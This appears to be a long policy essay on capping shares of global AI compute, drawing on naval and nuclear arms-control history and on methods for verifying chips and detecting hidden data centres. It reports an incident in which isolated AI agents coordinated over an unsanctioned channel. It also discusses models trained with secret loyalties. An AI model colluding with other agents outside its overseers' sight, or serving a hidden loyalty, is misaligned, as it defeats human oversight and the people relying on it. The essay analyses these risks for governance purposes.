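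Under a similar rule for compute, the four firms that secretly agreed to refuse customers could count as one actor with a 60% share, if the refusal was meant to gain power over others. But conduct is evidence only after the parties have acted, so if their first joint act is to seize power, the finding will come too late.

Similar behaviour can also have innocent causes. In 1993 the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of a decision against wood-pulp producers that had announced similar prices at similar times. It held that parallel conduct does not prove collusion unless collusion is the only plausible explanation. This standard would be hard to apply to AI, because two copies of one model may make the same choice without agreement or communication.

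### Copies of one AI model

Suppose one developer has two unrelated models that together run on 40% of the world's AI compute, with 4,000 customers each using an equal part of it and half of them using each model. If the cap counts each model copy toward the customer using it, each customer has 0.01%. If it counts all copies toward the developer, the developer has 40%. If it treats each model as an actor, each model has 20%.

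Counting by user makes sense if the copies do what their users ask, because a hospital and an army that use the same model are not pursuing a common goal. But counting by user would miss a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways an entire AI workforce could share one. The systems could be copies of a single loyal model, variants of one loyal model with different further training and instructions, or independent systems that the same loyal AI researchers designed.

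A rule that counts identical copies together would cover only copies of a single model. Extending it to all models descended from a common ancestor would also cover variants. Neither version would link independent systems that share only their designers. An army that buys AI from two suppliers for safety would therefore need to know whether both had adapted the same base model, and who or what had designed each system.

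Counting by developer works well for models that customers use over the internet, because the developer can change or withdraw all the copies at once. It works less well when customers download a model and run it themselves, because the developer can no longer alter those copies. Any loyalty the developer had trained into them would remain. A hidden loyalty might benefit the developer's chief executive, but Davidson and colleagues also mention government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries.

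This way of counting would also penalise a developer for being popular. Customers who can move to a competitor within a day do not depend much on their current supplier, even if it has 40% of the market. A regulator could presume that the developer controls the copies it hosts, and drop the presumption if outside auditors confirm that customers can keep a fixed version and leave easily.

AI systems themselves could count as an actor because they may act together without orders from users or developers. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the investigators' finding that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated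 over an unsanctioned channel and worked together for several days.

Separate accounts and separate machines are therefore weak evidence that AI agents are separate actors. Counting by developer would have grouped these agents correctly, since all were OpenAI's, but it would have attributed to OpenAI a joint effort that the company had not authorised. The incident doesn't show that agents from different developers would work together. If they did, counting by developer or by model would treat them as separate actors, and only a rule based on joint conduct would group them.

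None of the three ways of counting copies is enough alone, but a cap could use all of them in separate registers, as with owners and users of hardware. The register of models would be the hardest to keep, because someone would have to decide how much retraining turns a copy into a new model. A developer near its limit would have an incentive to sell slightly different versions of a model under several names.

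### Proxies and ordinary allies

Any aggregation rule can be too narrow or too broad. If it is too narrow, a company could evade the cap by splitting itself up, a government by letting friendly firms hold its compute, or a developer by renaming its models. A rule that is too broad penalises ordinary cooperation. Two small countries that share a data centre could count as one actor, and so could a group of hospitals that use the same software.

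The problem with a broad rule is especially serious for alliances, because a cap's safety depends partly on whether the other actors can combine against the strongest one. Suppose a 30% cap applies to alliances as well as single states, and strength is proportional to share. If the leader holds 30%, no lawful alliance can be stronger than the leader, so the rule outlaws the main check on the actor it was meant to restrain.

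The CFE Treaty avoided this by setting a higher ceiling for groups of states than for single states. A cap on compute could likewise allow 30% for a state and 50% for an alliance. An alliance at 50% would then outmatch a leading state at 30% if the alliance could use more than 60% of its strength in time. But the alliance might also be able to overpower everyone outside it. This is a version of Simpson's objection that a coalition can dominate even where no single member can.

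An alliance near its ceiling would also have a reason to turn away countries that need protection. If an alliance with 48% of the world's compute admitted a threatened state with 5%, it would have 53%. To get back under a 50% cap, its members would have to transfer 3% of the world's compute to outsiders, or switch off 6%, because switching off chips also shrinks the world total. The drafters could allow a temporary excess when a member is under attack, but they would then have to decide who determines that an attack has begun.

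## What did naval and nuclear ceilings achieve?

States have twice put numerical ceilings on the weapons that mattered most to the balance of power. From 1922 to 1936 the leading naval powers limited their battle fleets in fixed ratios. From 1972 to 2026 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear forces under a series of agreements. None of the ceilings was permanent, but they mostly held for the weapons they covered. In both cases the parties put more effort into weapons outside the limits.

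### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan, which had fought on the same side in World War I, were all building or planning large new battleships. When they met in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by listing the ships each navy should give up. The list had 66 ships, some of them in service and others half-built or only planned. Thirty were American, including 15 under construction that had already cost over $330 million.

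Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (FCDO 1924, the official British print). Of the 1,715,000-ton total, the United States and Britain each had 30.6%, Japan 18.4%, and France and Italy 10.2% each. The ceilings were level caps, set in tons, but because the parties fixed all five together, they worked as a share cap among the signatories.

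The final tonnages depended on a bargain over Japan's new battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had proposed 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, figures that a U.S. Navy history gives as the final ones. But Japan refused to scrap *Mutsu*. Under the compromise described in Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, Japan kept the ship, the United States finished two battleships that were over 90% complete, and Britain, which had none under construction, could build two new ones. In return, the navies scrapped more of their older ships.

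No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With agreed exceptions, the parties stopped building capital ships for ten years, and after that a navy could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old. The treaty also capped total carrier tonnage at 135,000 each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, again a ratio of five to three.

The navies scrapped the ships that the Washington Naval Treaty required them to scrap. In November 1924 the US Navy sank the battleship *Washington*, which was about three-quarters complete, in target practice. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments had to tell one another when they laid down a replacement ship and how much it would displace. Otherwise they relied on naval attachés, published budgets and spies.

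### Why the United States accepted parity

The United States could probably have outbuilt both Britain and Japan. It had by far the largest economy in the world, and the building programme Congress approved in 1916 would have given it a more modern battle fleet than Britain's within a few years. But Congress no longer wanted to pay for it. In May 1921 the Senate voted 74 to 0 to ask the president to negotiate naval cuts with both countries. Under the treaty, the United States gave up ships it might never have finished, and in exchange its rivals gave up ships too.

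The conference produced other agreements that suited Washington. Britain let its alliance with Japan lapse, so American planners no longer had to consider fighting both navies at once. The Japanese delegation wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers read its telegrams from Tokyo and learned Japan would settle for 60% if pressed.

Japan had its own reasons to settle. Its navy was taking up about a third of the national budget. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of the delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that a limit on Japan's fleet would also make the Americans reduce theirs and so lessen the threat to Japan in the Pacific. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines,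 so an American fleet would have had to fight Japan far from a well-equipped base.

The American concession is weaker evidence for an AI cap than it looks, because the United States gave up a lead it only expected to have. Britain still had the largest navy in 1921. A 30% cap on compute, by contrast, would require the United States to give up most of what it now holds, if all compute on its territory counted toward its share.

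### Cruisers and the London Treaty

The Washington Treaty let navies build any number of smaller warships, including cruisers, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Cruisers built to these limits quickly became standard, and the main navies ordered ships much larger than the light cruisers they had built during the First World War.

A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits to cruisers and failed. France and Italy stayed away, and the United States and Britain could not agree. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted larger ships that could travel farther.

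The same five countries tried again and signed the London Naval Treaty in April 1930. They agreed not to start building replacement battleships before the end of 1936, according to the text on NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted ceilings on their smaller warships, but France and Italy did not.

| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US ceiling |
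|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Together, these ceilings allowed Japan almost 70% of the American tonnage. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so until 1936 its heavy cruisers would total at most 150,000 tons and Japan's would total 72% as much.

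The designers of a share cap might copy a clause from the London Treaty. It let a party exceed its ceiling if a country outside the agreement built ships that threatened that party's security. The party had to notify the other two, which could then raise their own ceilings in proportion to keep the ratio among the three the same.

### How navies got around the limits

Some navies understated the size of their ships. Japan announced the cruiser *Mogami* at 8,500 tons, but it displaced around 11,000. Italy's *Zara* class exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. The British found this out in 1936, when one of the class, the *Gorizia*, docked at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion.

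Others exploited the treaties' wording. The Washington Treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to displace less. The London Treaty closed this loophole while the ship was still under construction. The United States stretched a clause that let navies add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship for protection against air and submarine attack. It applied the clause to two carriers it was still building, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, raising each from the permitted 33,000 tons to about 36,000.

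Exceeding the weight limits had little effect on the overall naval balance. A cruiser 15% or even 30% over the limit was a better ship, but it was still one cruiser, and the other navies could count how many there were.

### Why Japan left

Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. Their leader, Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation to the navy minister), had opposed the 60% figure as an adviser at the Washington conference. The officers had a military argument as well as a grievance about status. Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as large as the defender's. If Japan had 70% of American tonnage, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, slightly too small to attack with confidence. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times the size, which was above the planners' threshold.

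The difference looks bigger under Lanchester's square law for battles. If the ships are of equal quality, a fleet with 70% of the enemy's numbers has 49% of the enemy's fighting strength, and a fleet with 60% has 36%. The ratio was less threatening in practice because the United States also had an Atlantic coast to defend and, for most of the period, did not build up to its limits. Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty strength until 1934.

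The London Treaty turned the dispute into a constitutional crisis. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the treaty over the objections of the naval staff, who said he had infringed the emperor's right of command over the armed forces. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi in November 1930, and he died the following year. Over the next few years the navy forced out many of the officers who had supported the treaties.

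Japan now demanded equal ceilings, which the United States and Britain refused. The Washington Treaty had no fixed end date, but any party could end it from 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Britain began two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. That November Japan began the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and displaced over 60,000 tons.

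### Did the naval limits delay war, save money or redirect competition?

The limits stopped the battleship race for about 15 years. Apart from the two that Britain built under the compromise, the three largest navies started no battleships between the signing of the treaty and 1937. American naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1923, though some of that fall would have happened anyway as the country demobilised. Navies later spent part of the savings on cruisers.

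Historians disagree about the naval treaties' effect on war. In *Sunken Treaties* (1994), Emily Goldman argues that the Washington agreements worked because the powers settled political disputes in Asia at the same time, and that later conferences did worse because they concentrated on ships. Robert Kaufman is more critical in *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), arguing that the treaties restrained the democracies more than Japan, partly because the American and British governments built less than the treaties allowed.

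Stephen Pelz, in *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), puts more weight on the collapse of the limits. Once they had gone, the United States could use its larger industry, and in 1940 Congress authorised expanding the fleet by about 70%. The Japanese navy estimated that it had about 70% of American naval strength in late 1941 and would have 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Japanese leaders who already expected a war had a reason to start it while they still had a chance.

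Pelz's account is compatible with the view that the limits delayed a war, but nobody can test what would have happened without them. A naval race in the 1920s might have bankrupted Japan or provoked an earlier attack. The treaties also did not cover armies, and Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931 while the naval limits were in force. The war in China and the American oil embargo of 1941 contributed as much as the naval balance to the outbreak of the Pacific war.

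The case that the treaties redirected competition is stronger. They stopped the construction of many battleships and battlecruisers, and several navies converted leftover hulls into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed. Two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, began as capital ships that the treaty barred Japan from finishing. Navies would have developed carriers anyway, but the treaty gave them large hulls and an incentive to convert them.

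### From counting launchers to counting warheads

Nuclear arms control began with a similar gap between what the parties counted and what they could do. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a five-year Interim Agreement, which froze their launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The United States could have up to about 1,700 and the Soviet Union about 2,350. Washington accepted the unequal numbers partly because the agreement left out bombers, of which the United States had more.

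The agreement also put no limit on warheads. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. It converted 31 submarines, with 16 launch tubes each, to carry Poseidon missiles, which typically had ten warheads. Those 496 launchers could then deliver about 5,000 warheads without adding to the launcher count. The Soviet Union soon deployed such missiles too, and both countries' strategic warheads increased through the 1970s and most of the 1980s.

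A second agreement, SALT II, would have limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads, but the US Senate never ratified it. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, finally capped warheads, limiting each side to 6,000 on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The parties assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could look under a missile's nose cone to check that it carried no more than that.

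New START, in force from February 2011, lowered the limits again, to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total, including those not in use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The last limit was meant to prevent breakout, a sudden move from compliance to a large lead, by stopping either side from keeping a big reserve of empty launchers. The parties exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved weapons, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The warhead count was still partly a convention, because the treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. The Federation estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers.

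The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, credits American and Russian diplomacy with helping to cut the global nuclear arsenal by more than 80% since the height of the Cold War (quoted in ABC News, *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, 2026). But the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason to keep the weapons, and in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. The treaties' more distinctive contribution was information, which let each side plan for the other's actual forces instead of the forces it might have.

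All the naval and nuclear ceilings came with an end date or a way out.

| Agreement | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty | Tonnage of capital ships and carriers | 1923–1936 | Japan gave two years' notice |
| London Treaty | Tonnage of smaller warships | 1930–1936 | Nearly all of it expired on schedule |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Missile launchers | 1972–1977 | Expired; both sides kept to it informally |
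| START | Missiles, bombers and warheads | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| New START | Deployed warheads and launchers | 2011–2026 | Expired |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the companion to the SALT I agreement, limited missile defences and had no end date. Either party could withdraw with six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. The CFE Treaty was also of unlimited duration, and Russia withdrew from it.

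### What has happened since New START expired

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, well before the treaty ended, and stopped sharing data, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

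New START ran for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five more (Russia Matters, *Is There Life After New START?*, 2026). The United States and Russia had used the extension in 2021, so they could not simply renew the treaty. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe its main limits informally for another year, which President Trump called a good idea. In January 2026 Trump said, "If it expires, it expires" (Sasipornkarn, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*, 2026). The United States had not formally responded to Putin's offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026).

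Trump then called for a new and better treaty. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part and argued that Russia and the United States should make cuts first. Liang reports that on 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. American and Russian negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but American officials did not confirm it.

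These contacts achieved little. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") cited a source who said that the two countries were not discussing the matter and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

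The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States and Russia could each nearly double their deployed arsenals by adding warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have, though it considers a full increase very unlikely. Congress has provided $62 million towards reopening launch tubes that the US Navy had closed on its submarines to comply with New START. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) expects both countries' deployments to rise in the coming years.

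China's position illustrates a problem for any cap with a few large holders. SIPRI estimates that Russia and the United States have about 83% of the world's usable warheads. China has about 620, or roughly 6%, but is adding to them faster than any other country. The two largest holders want to limit China's arsenal before it grows further, while China wants them to reduce theirs first.

One possible compromise is a limit high enough for China to accept. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis's point that China is unlikely to exceed 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it fills all its launchers. The United States, Russia and China could therefore promise to observe New START's old limit on launchers. The Council warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification. The promise would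 also leave warheads unlimited, as SALT I did.

### How far does AI compute resemble warships and missiles?

Compute has some of the features that made battleships practical to limit. Only a few countries could make a battleship's armour plate and heavy guns, and no country could build one unnoticed. Large AI systems likewise need chips that only a few companies make and data centres that are easy to notice. An international register of large data centres is therefore as plausible as the naval treaties' lists of ships.

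The resemblance is weaker for individual chips. The three largest navies kept fifty capital ships in 1922, and the treaty named every one. The world's AI compute consists of millions of chips, which are far easier to smuggle because they fit in a suitcase or a crate.

Compute also grows too fast for the naval method. A battleship could serve for 20 years, so a ceiling in tons could stay the same for 15. If compute continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, the world would have about 390 times as much after five years, the term of the SALT I agreement. Scrapping would also achieve less, because if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, everything that existed three years ago is about 6% of today's total. The building holiday would be the more useful part of the Washington Treaty to copy, because it stopped additions to the fleet.

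A pause in building data centres would mean giving up far more than the naval building holiday did. Cancelling a battleship reduces a government's military strength but saves it money, and those savings were largely why Congress welcomed the naval limits. A government that stops building data centres loses tax revenue, medical research and commercial services as well as military capacity. Most of the hardware also belongs to companies, which would lobby against the limit and might sue, whereas no shipping company had a stake in keeping the battleship *Washington* afloat.

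Software creates a problem similar to multiple warheads. SALT I still counted a launcher as one when it gained ten warheads, and a compute cap would likewise count a chip as one even if a better algorithm let it do ten times as much useful work. The change can happen faster with software, because a company can install it on all its chips in days. The United States had to refit its submarines to carry Poseidon, and even adding warheads to existing submarine missiles today would take many months because each boat has to return to port.

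Copying can also reduce a lead. A rival that steals a model, or downloads a published one, gets in an afternoon what may have taken months to train. No navy could acquire a battleship that way. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model at scale.

A cap on AI may also leave less room for error than a cap on nuclear weapons. Russia may have exceeded its warhead limit in 2024, but any excess made little difference to deterrence because each side could still destroy the other. Extra compute might matter more if it accelerates the feedback loop in AI research that worries Aarne and Petrie. If that loop is strong, inspectors would have to find breaches while they were still small, and much faster than Britain discovered the true weight of Italy's cruisers.

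## Could secret breaches be detected?

Italy told the other naval powers that the cruiser *Gorizia* existed but understated its weight, and anyone allowed to weigh the ship could have exposed the lie. If Italy had built a cruiser in secret, someone would first have had to find it. Inspectors enforcing a cap on AI-enabled power would face both problems, since they would have to check declared holdings and search for undeclared ones. Checking declared chips looks achievable, though some of the technology doesn't exist yet. Finding undeclared chips is much harder, and no search can prove that a country has no hidden data centre.

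### From the factory to the data centre

Counting AI chips is easiest at the factory because so few factories make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, says one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors there could record each chip before anyone could hide it. They could also compare the factory's output with its supplies. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only a handful of companies make, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*. If enough memory for 100,000 chips entered the supply chain and the factories reported making 80,000, their operators would have to explain the difference.

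A chip count would detect unrecorded production but not sabotage, which would be a problem if the chips were meant to report on themselves through flexHEGs. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each major bloc at every production site and locking the machinery to the approved design where possible. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each guarantee processor, at a site chosen at random. Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so a saboteur who altered one batch could not arrange to buy it.

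Rival states would also have to trust the design. Two blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs, so neither bloc could exploit a hidden flaw in its own processor. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could tolerate it if this raised the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

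Once the chips leave the factory, a registry would record who owns each one and, ideally, where it is. Inspectors would visit at random to confirm that the owner still had the chip and had not tampered with it. This would catch diversion, such as the removal of a chip from Dubai while it was still registered there. An owner could claim that a missing chip had broken, so Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

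Between visits, a flexHEG could report the chip's approximate location and keep a log of when it was on. The owner would have to explain any gaps, because someone who wanted to open a chip would probably switch it off first. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reports. Anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the protective casing to be perfect at first, so they would keep the visits and could add tamper-resistant cameras.

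A share cap on installed compute requires less information than many other AI agreements. To enforce a ban on large training runs, inspectors must establish what the chips are doing, but for a share cap they need only count the chips and identify who controls them. But inspecting the chips cannot show whether their owner secretly takes orders from someone else, so inspectors would also need contracts, share registers and board minutes.

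Much of the equipment is still at an early stage. In 2026 the think tank IFP recommended that government and industry develop prototypes and build a fully verifiable data centre. In November the AI Futures Project suggested a more modest first step: companies would disclose how they allocate their compute, and outsiders would verify the disclosures.

### What sampling can catch

Inspectors could not take every chip apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand, including detailed images of some of the chips. If inspectors test each device with probability *p* and an attacker has altered *n* devices, the chance that they test at least one altered device is

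1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1/1,000 and *n* at 1,000, this comes to 63%. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote mistakenly describes the formula as the chance of testing none, but their 63% is correct.)

| Altered devices | Chance of testing at least one, at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The tests must also recognise the alteration. If they succeed only half the time, the 63% falls to 39%.

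Breaking a share cap with altered devices would take a great many of them. By Stanford HAI's count, 1% of the world's compute is about 170,000 H100-equivalents, and testing even one in every thousand devices would almost certainly include some of the altered ones. But one compromised device may be enough to steal a model, as Aarne and Petrie note. Testing a sample of devices would therefore protect a cap on compute much better than a rule against copying models.

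The formula assumes that inspectors sample from all existing devices. If a chip is not in the registry, they will never select it, however many chips they test.

### Finding undeclared chips

Millions of chips without flexHEGs would already exist when a cap took effect, so the cap would have to begin with a census of them. Aarne and Petrie expect that most could be found fairly easily, since a small number of multinational companies own the great majority and export law already requires those companies to keep records. But a government could pressure companies to falsify those records.

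Public estimates are not accurate enough to detect secret breaches. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated its estimate of the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5%. The estimate relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and Epoch AI says it attributes ownership informally. A census with access to manufacturers' sales records should be more accurate, but those records would help least with smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, which is nearly 4% of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total.

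Inspectors could also look for electricity use and heat. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026. A hidden 1.5% would draw about 150 megawatts, nearly all of which would become heat that a satellite might detect. The owner could make detection harder by splitting the chips among 15 sites of 10 megawatts each, which would resemble ordinary factories. The owner could also build underground beside a hydroelectric dam, where the site would have its own power and cold water.

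Epoch AI's analysts have tried to map large data centres from satellite images, permits and other public sources. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the map covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025. An intelligence agency could do far better than a small research group. But the analysts were looking for legal data centres, and a state breaching a cap would try much harder to hide its own.

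Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for front companies, unexplained buildings and AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. In a nuclear precedent, Syria built a reactor without declaring it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors were visiting only declared sites. Israel discovered the building through its own intelligence and bombed it in 2007. The agency concluded four years later that it was very likely a reactor.

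People who work on a secret project may also report it. The United Nations brief recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside oversight. If each of a secret site's 200 staff independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 staff, the chance is 18%. Using AI systems to run the site would therefore remove potential whistleblowers, just as using AI soldiers would remove people who might refuse an order.

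Barnett mentions a similar limit on watching researchers. Relatively few people can advance the most capable AI, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. Inspectors could also interview researchers regularly about their work. Both methods would lose much of their value if AI systems did the research.

### Plan A and the MIRI draft agreement

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, combines many of these methods. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could visit. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Preparing the technology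 to monitor the whitesites would take one to two years.

The missing 1.5% would be about 257,000 H100-equivalents by Stanford HAI's count, enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in about a month and a half at full speed. But everyone else would have about 65 times as much compute, and the project calculates that a state which hid the 1.5% and used it to train the most dangerous military AI it could would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

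That estimate is less certain than it sounds. *Additional research for Plan A*, a companion page on the forum LessWrong, says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The plan also requires companies to publish their research, so a secret project could use everyone else's discoveries without sharing its own.

Phones and laptops would at first be exempt. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Even the Chinese government could not do that in secret. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, governments might limit it with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or both. At current growth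 rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a stricter agreement to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban would cover runs as large as those behind some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

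The agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week at full speed to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, and the agreement would also restrict research that could make small clusters dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI, end the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information.

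The MIRI draft makes an unmonitored cluster of 17 H100s a violation, while Plan A is meant to work for a decade with 1.5% of the world's chips missing. A share cap could tolerate even more missing chips. Suppose a leader has 28 of the world's 100 declared units of compute and hides another 1.5. Its true share is 29.5/101.5, or about 29%, still under a 30% cap. To reach a true share of 40%, it would have to hide 20 units. At today's scale, that is more than 3 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 2 gigawatts of power and be very hard to hide. But a hidden stock too small to break the cap could still be enough to develop one dangerous capability.

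### Why permanence makes detection harder

As algorithms improve, a small hidden stock of chips becomes more dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, it falls about 59,000-fold in ten years. A capability that takes a million H100s running for 100 days today would then take 17 H100s running for the same period. A hidden stock of 1,000 H100s would be enough after a little over six years.

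Meanwhile, the same stock would shrink as a share of the world's compute. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, a stock that is 1.5% of it today will be about 0.015% in five years. Inspectors who looked only at shares would worry less about the stock each year, even as its owner became able to do more with it.

Aarne and Petrie think that inspectors could reasonably focus on the largest holders. Better algorithms also help actors with more compute, who can use that compute to develop defences, so an agreement may only need to govern the most advanced systems at the time. This is plausible for cyber attacks if defenders can find and fix the weaknesses first. It is less reassuring for an engineered virus, because a vaccine takes time to make and distribute however much compute the defenders have.

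*Introducing Plan A* predicts that verification will fail once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university might own, because anyone could then hide a few scattered machines. It therefore says the deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. A permanent cap would have to keep working even after dangerous training became this easy to hide.

Governments could try to slow the improvement of algorithms, but this might not prevent secret breaches. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader argued that restrictions on data centres would fail if researchers could still publish more efficient methods. He wanted legal limits on publication, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know of any extremely efficient method, and each could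 secretly use it. Limiting publication might keep the method from small groups, but the two governments would still have the same reasons to distrust each other.

Barnett's paper examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. Smugglers could scatter chips too widely to trace, or states that refuse inspections could accumulate them. Governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips before it began, and some might refuse to open military data centres. Barnett considers the spread of untracked hardware difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress almost impossible. He also warns that governments may see no clear sign before it is too late, because nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much. He therefore advises them to act early, for instance by requiring new chips to report their location.

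Some of his advice conflicts with the purpose of a share cap. He suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and giving them remote access instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres where inspectors could easily count it. But that would increase the share of the companies that own those data centres, and five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute. A successful share cap would spread ownership, perhaps to countries with weak inspectorates. Many owners could keep their chips at a few jointly monitored sites, but whoever controlled a site could seize the chips there.

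A permanent inspection system also faces more attempts to cheat. If it catches 90% of serious attempts and there is one each decade, the chance that at least one succeeds within a century is 65%. But each attempt must stay secret long enough to matter. If inspectors have a 20% chance each year of discovering a hidden project, it has an 11% chance of lasting ten years and a 64% chance of lasting two. At that rate, inspectors would probably find a project in time if it took a decade to become dangerous, but probably not if better algorithms cut that to two years.

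### Weapons, capability and decisions

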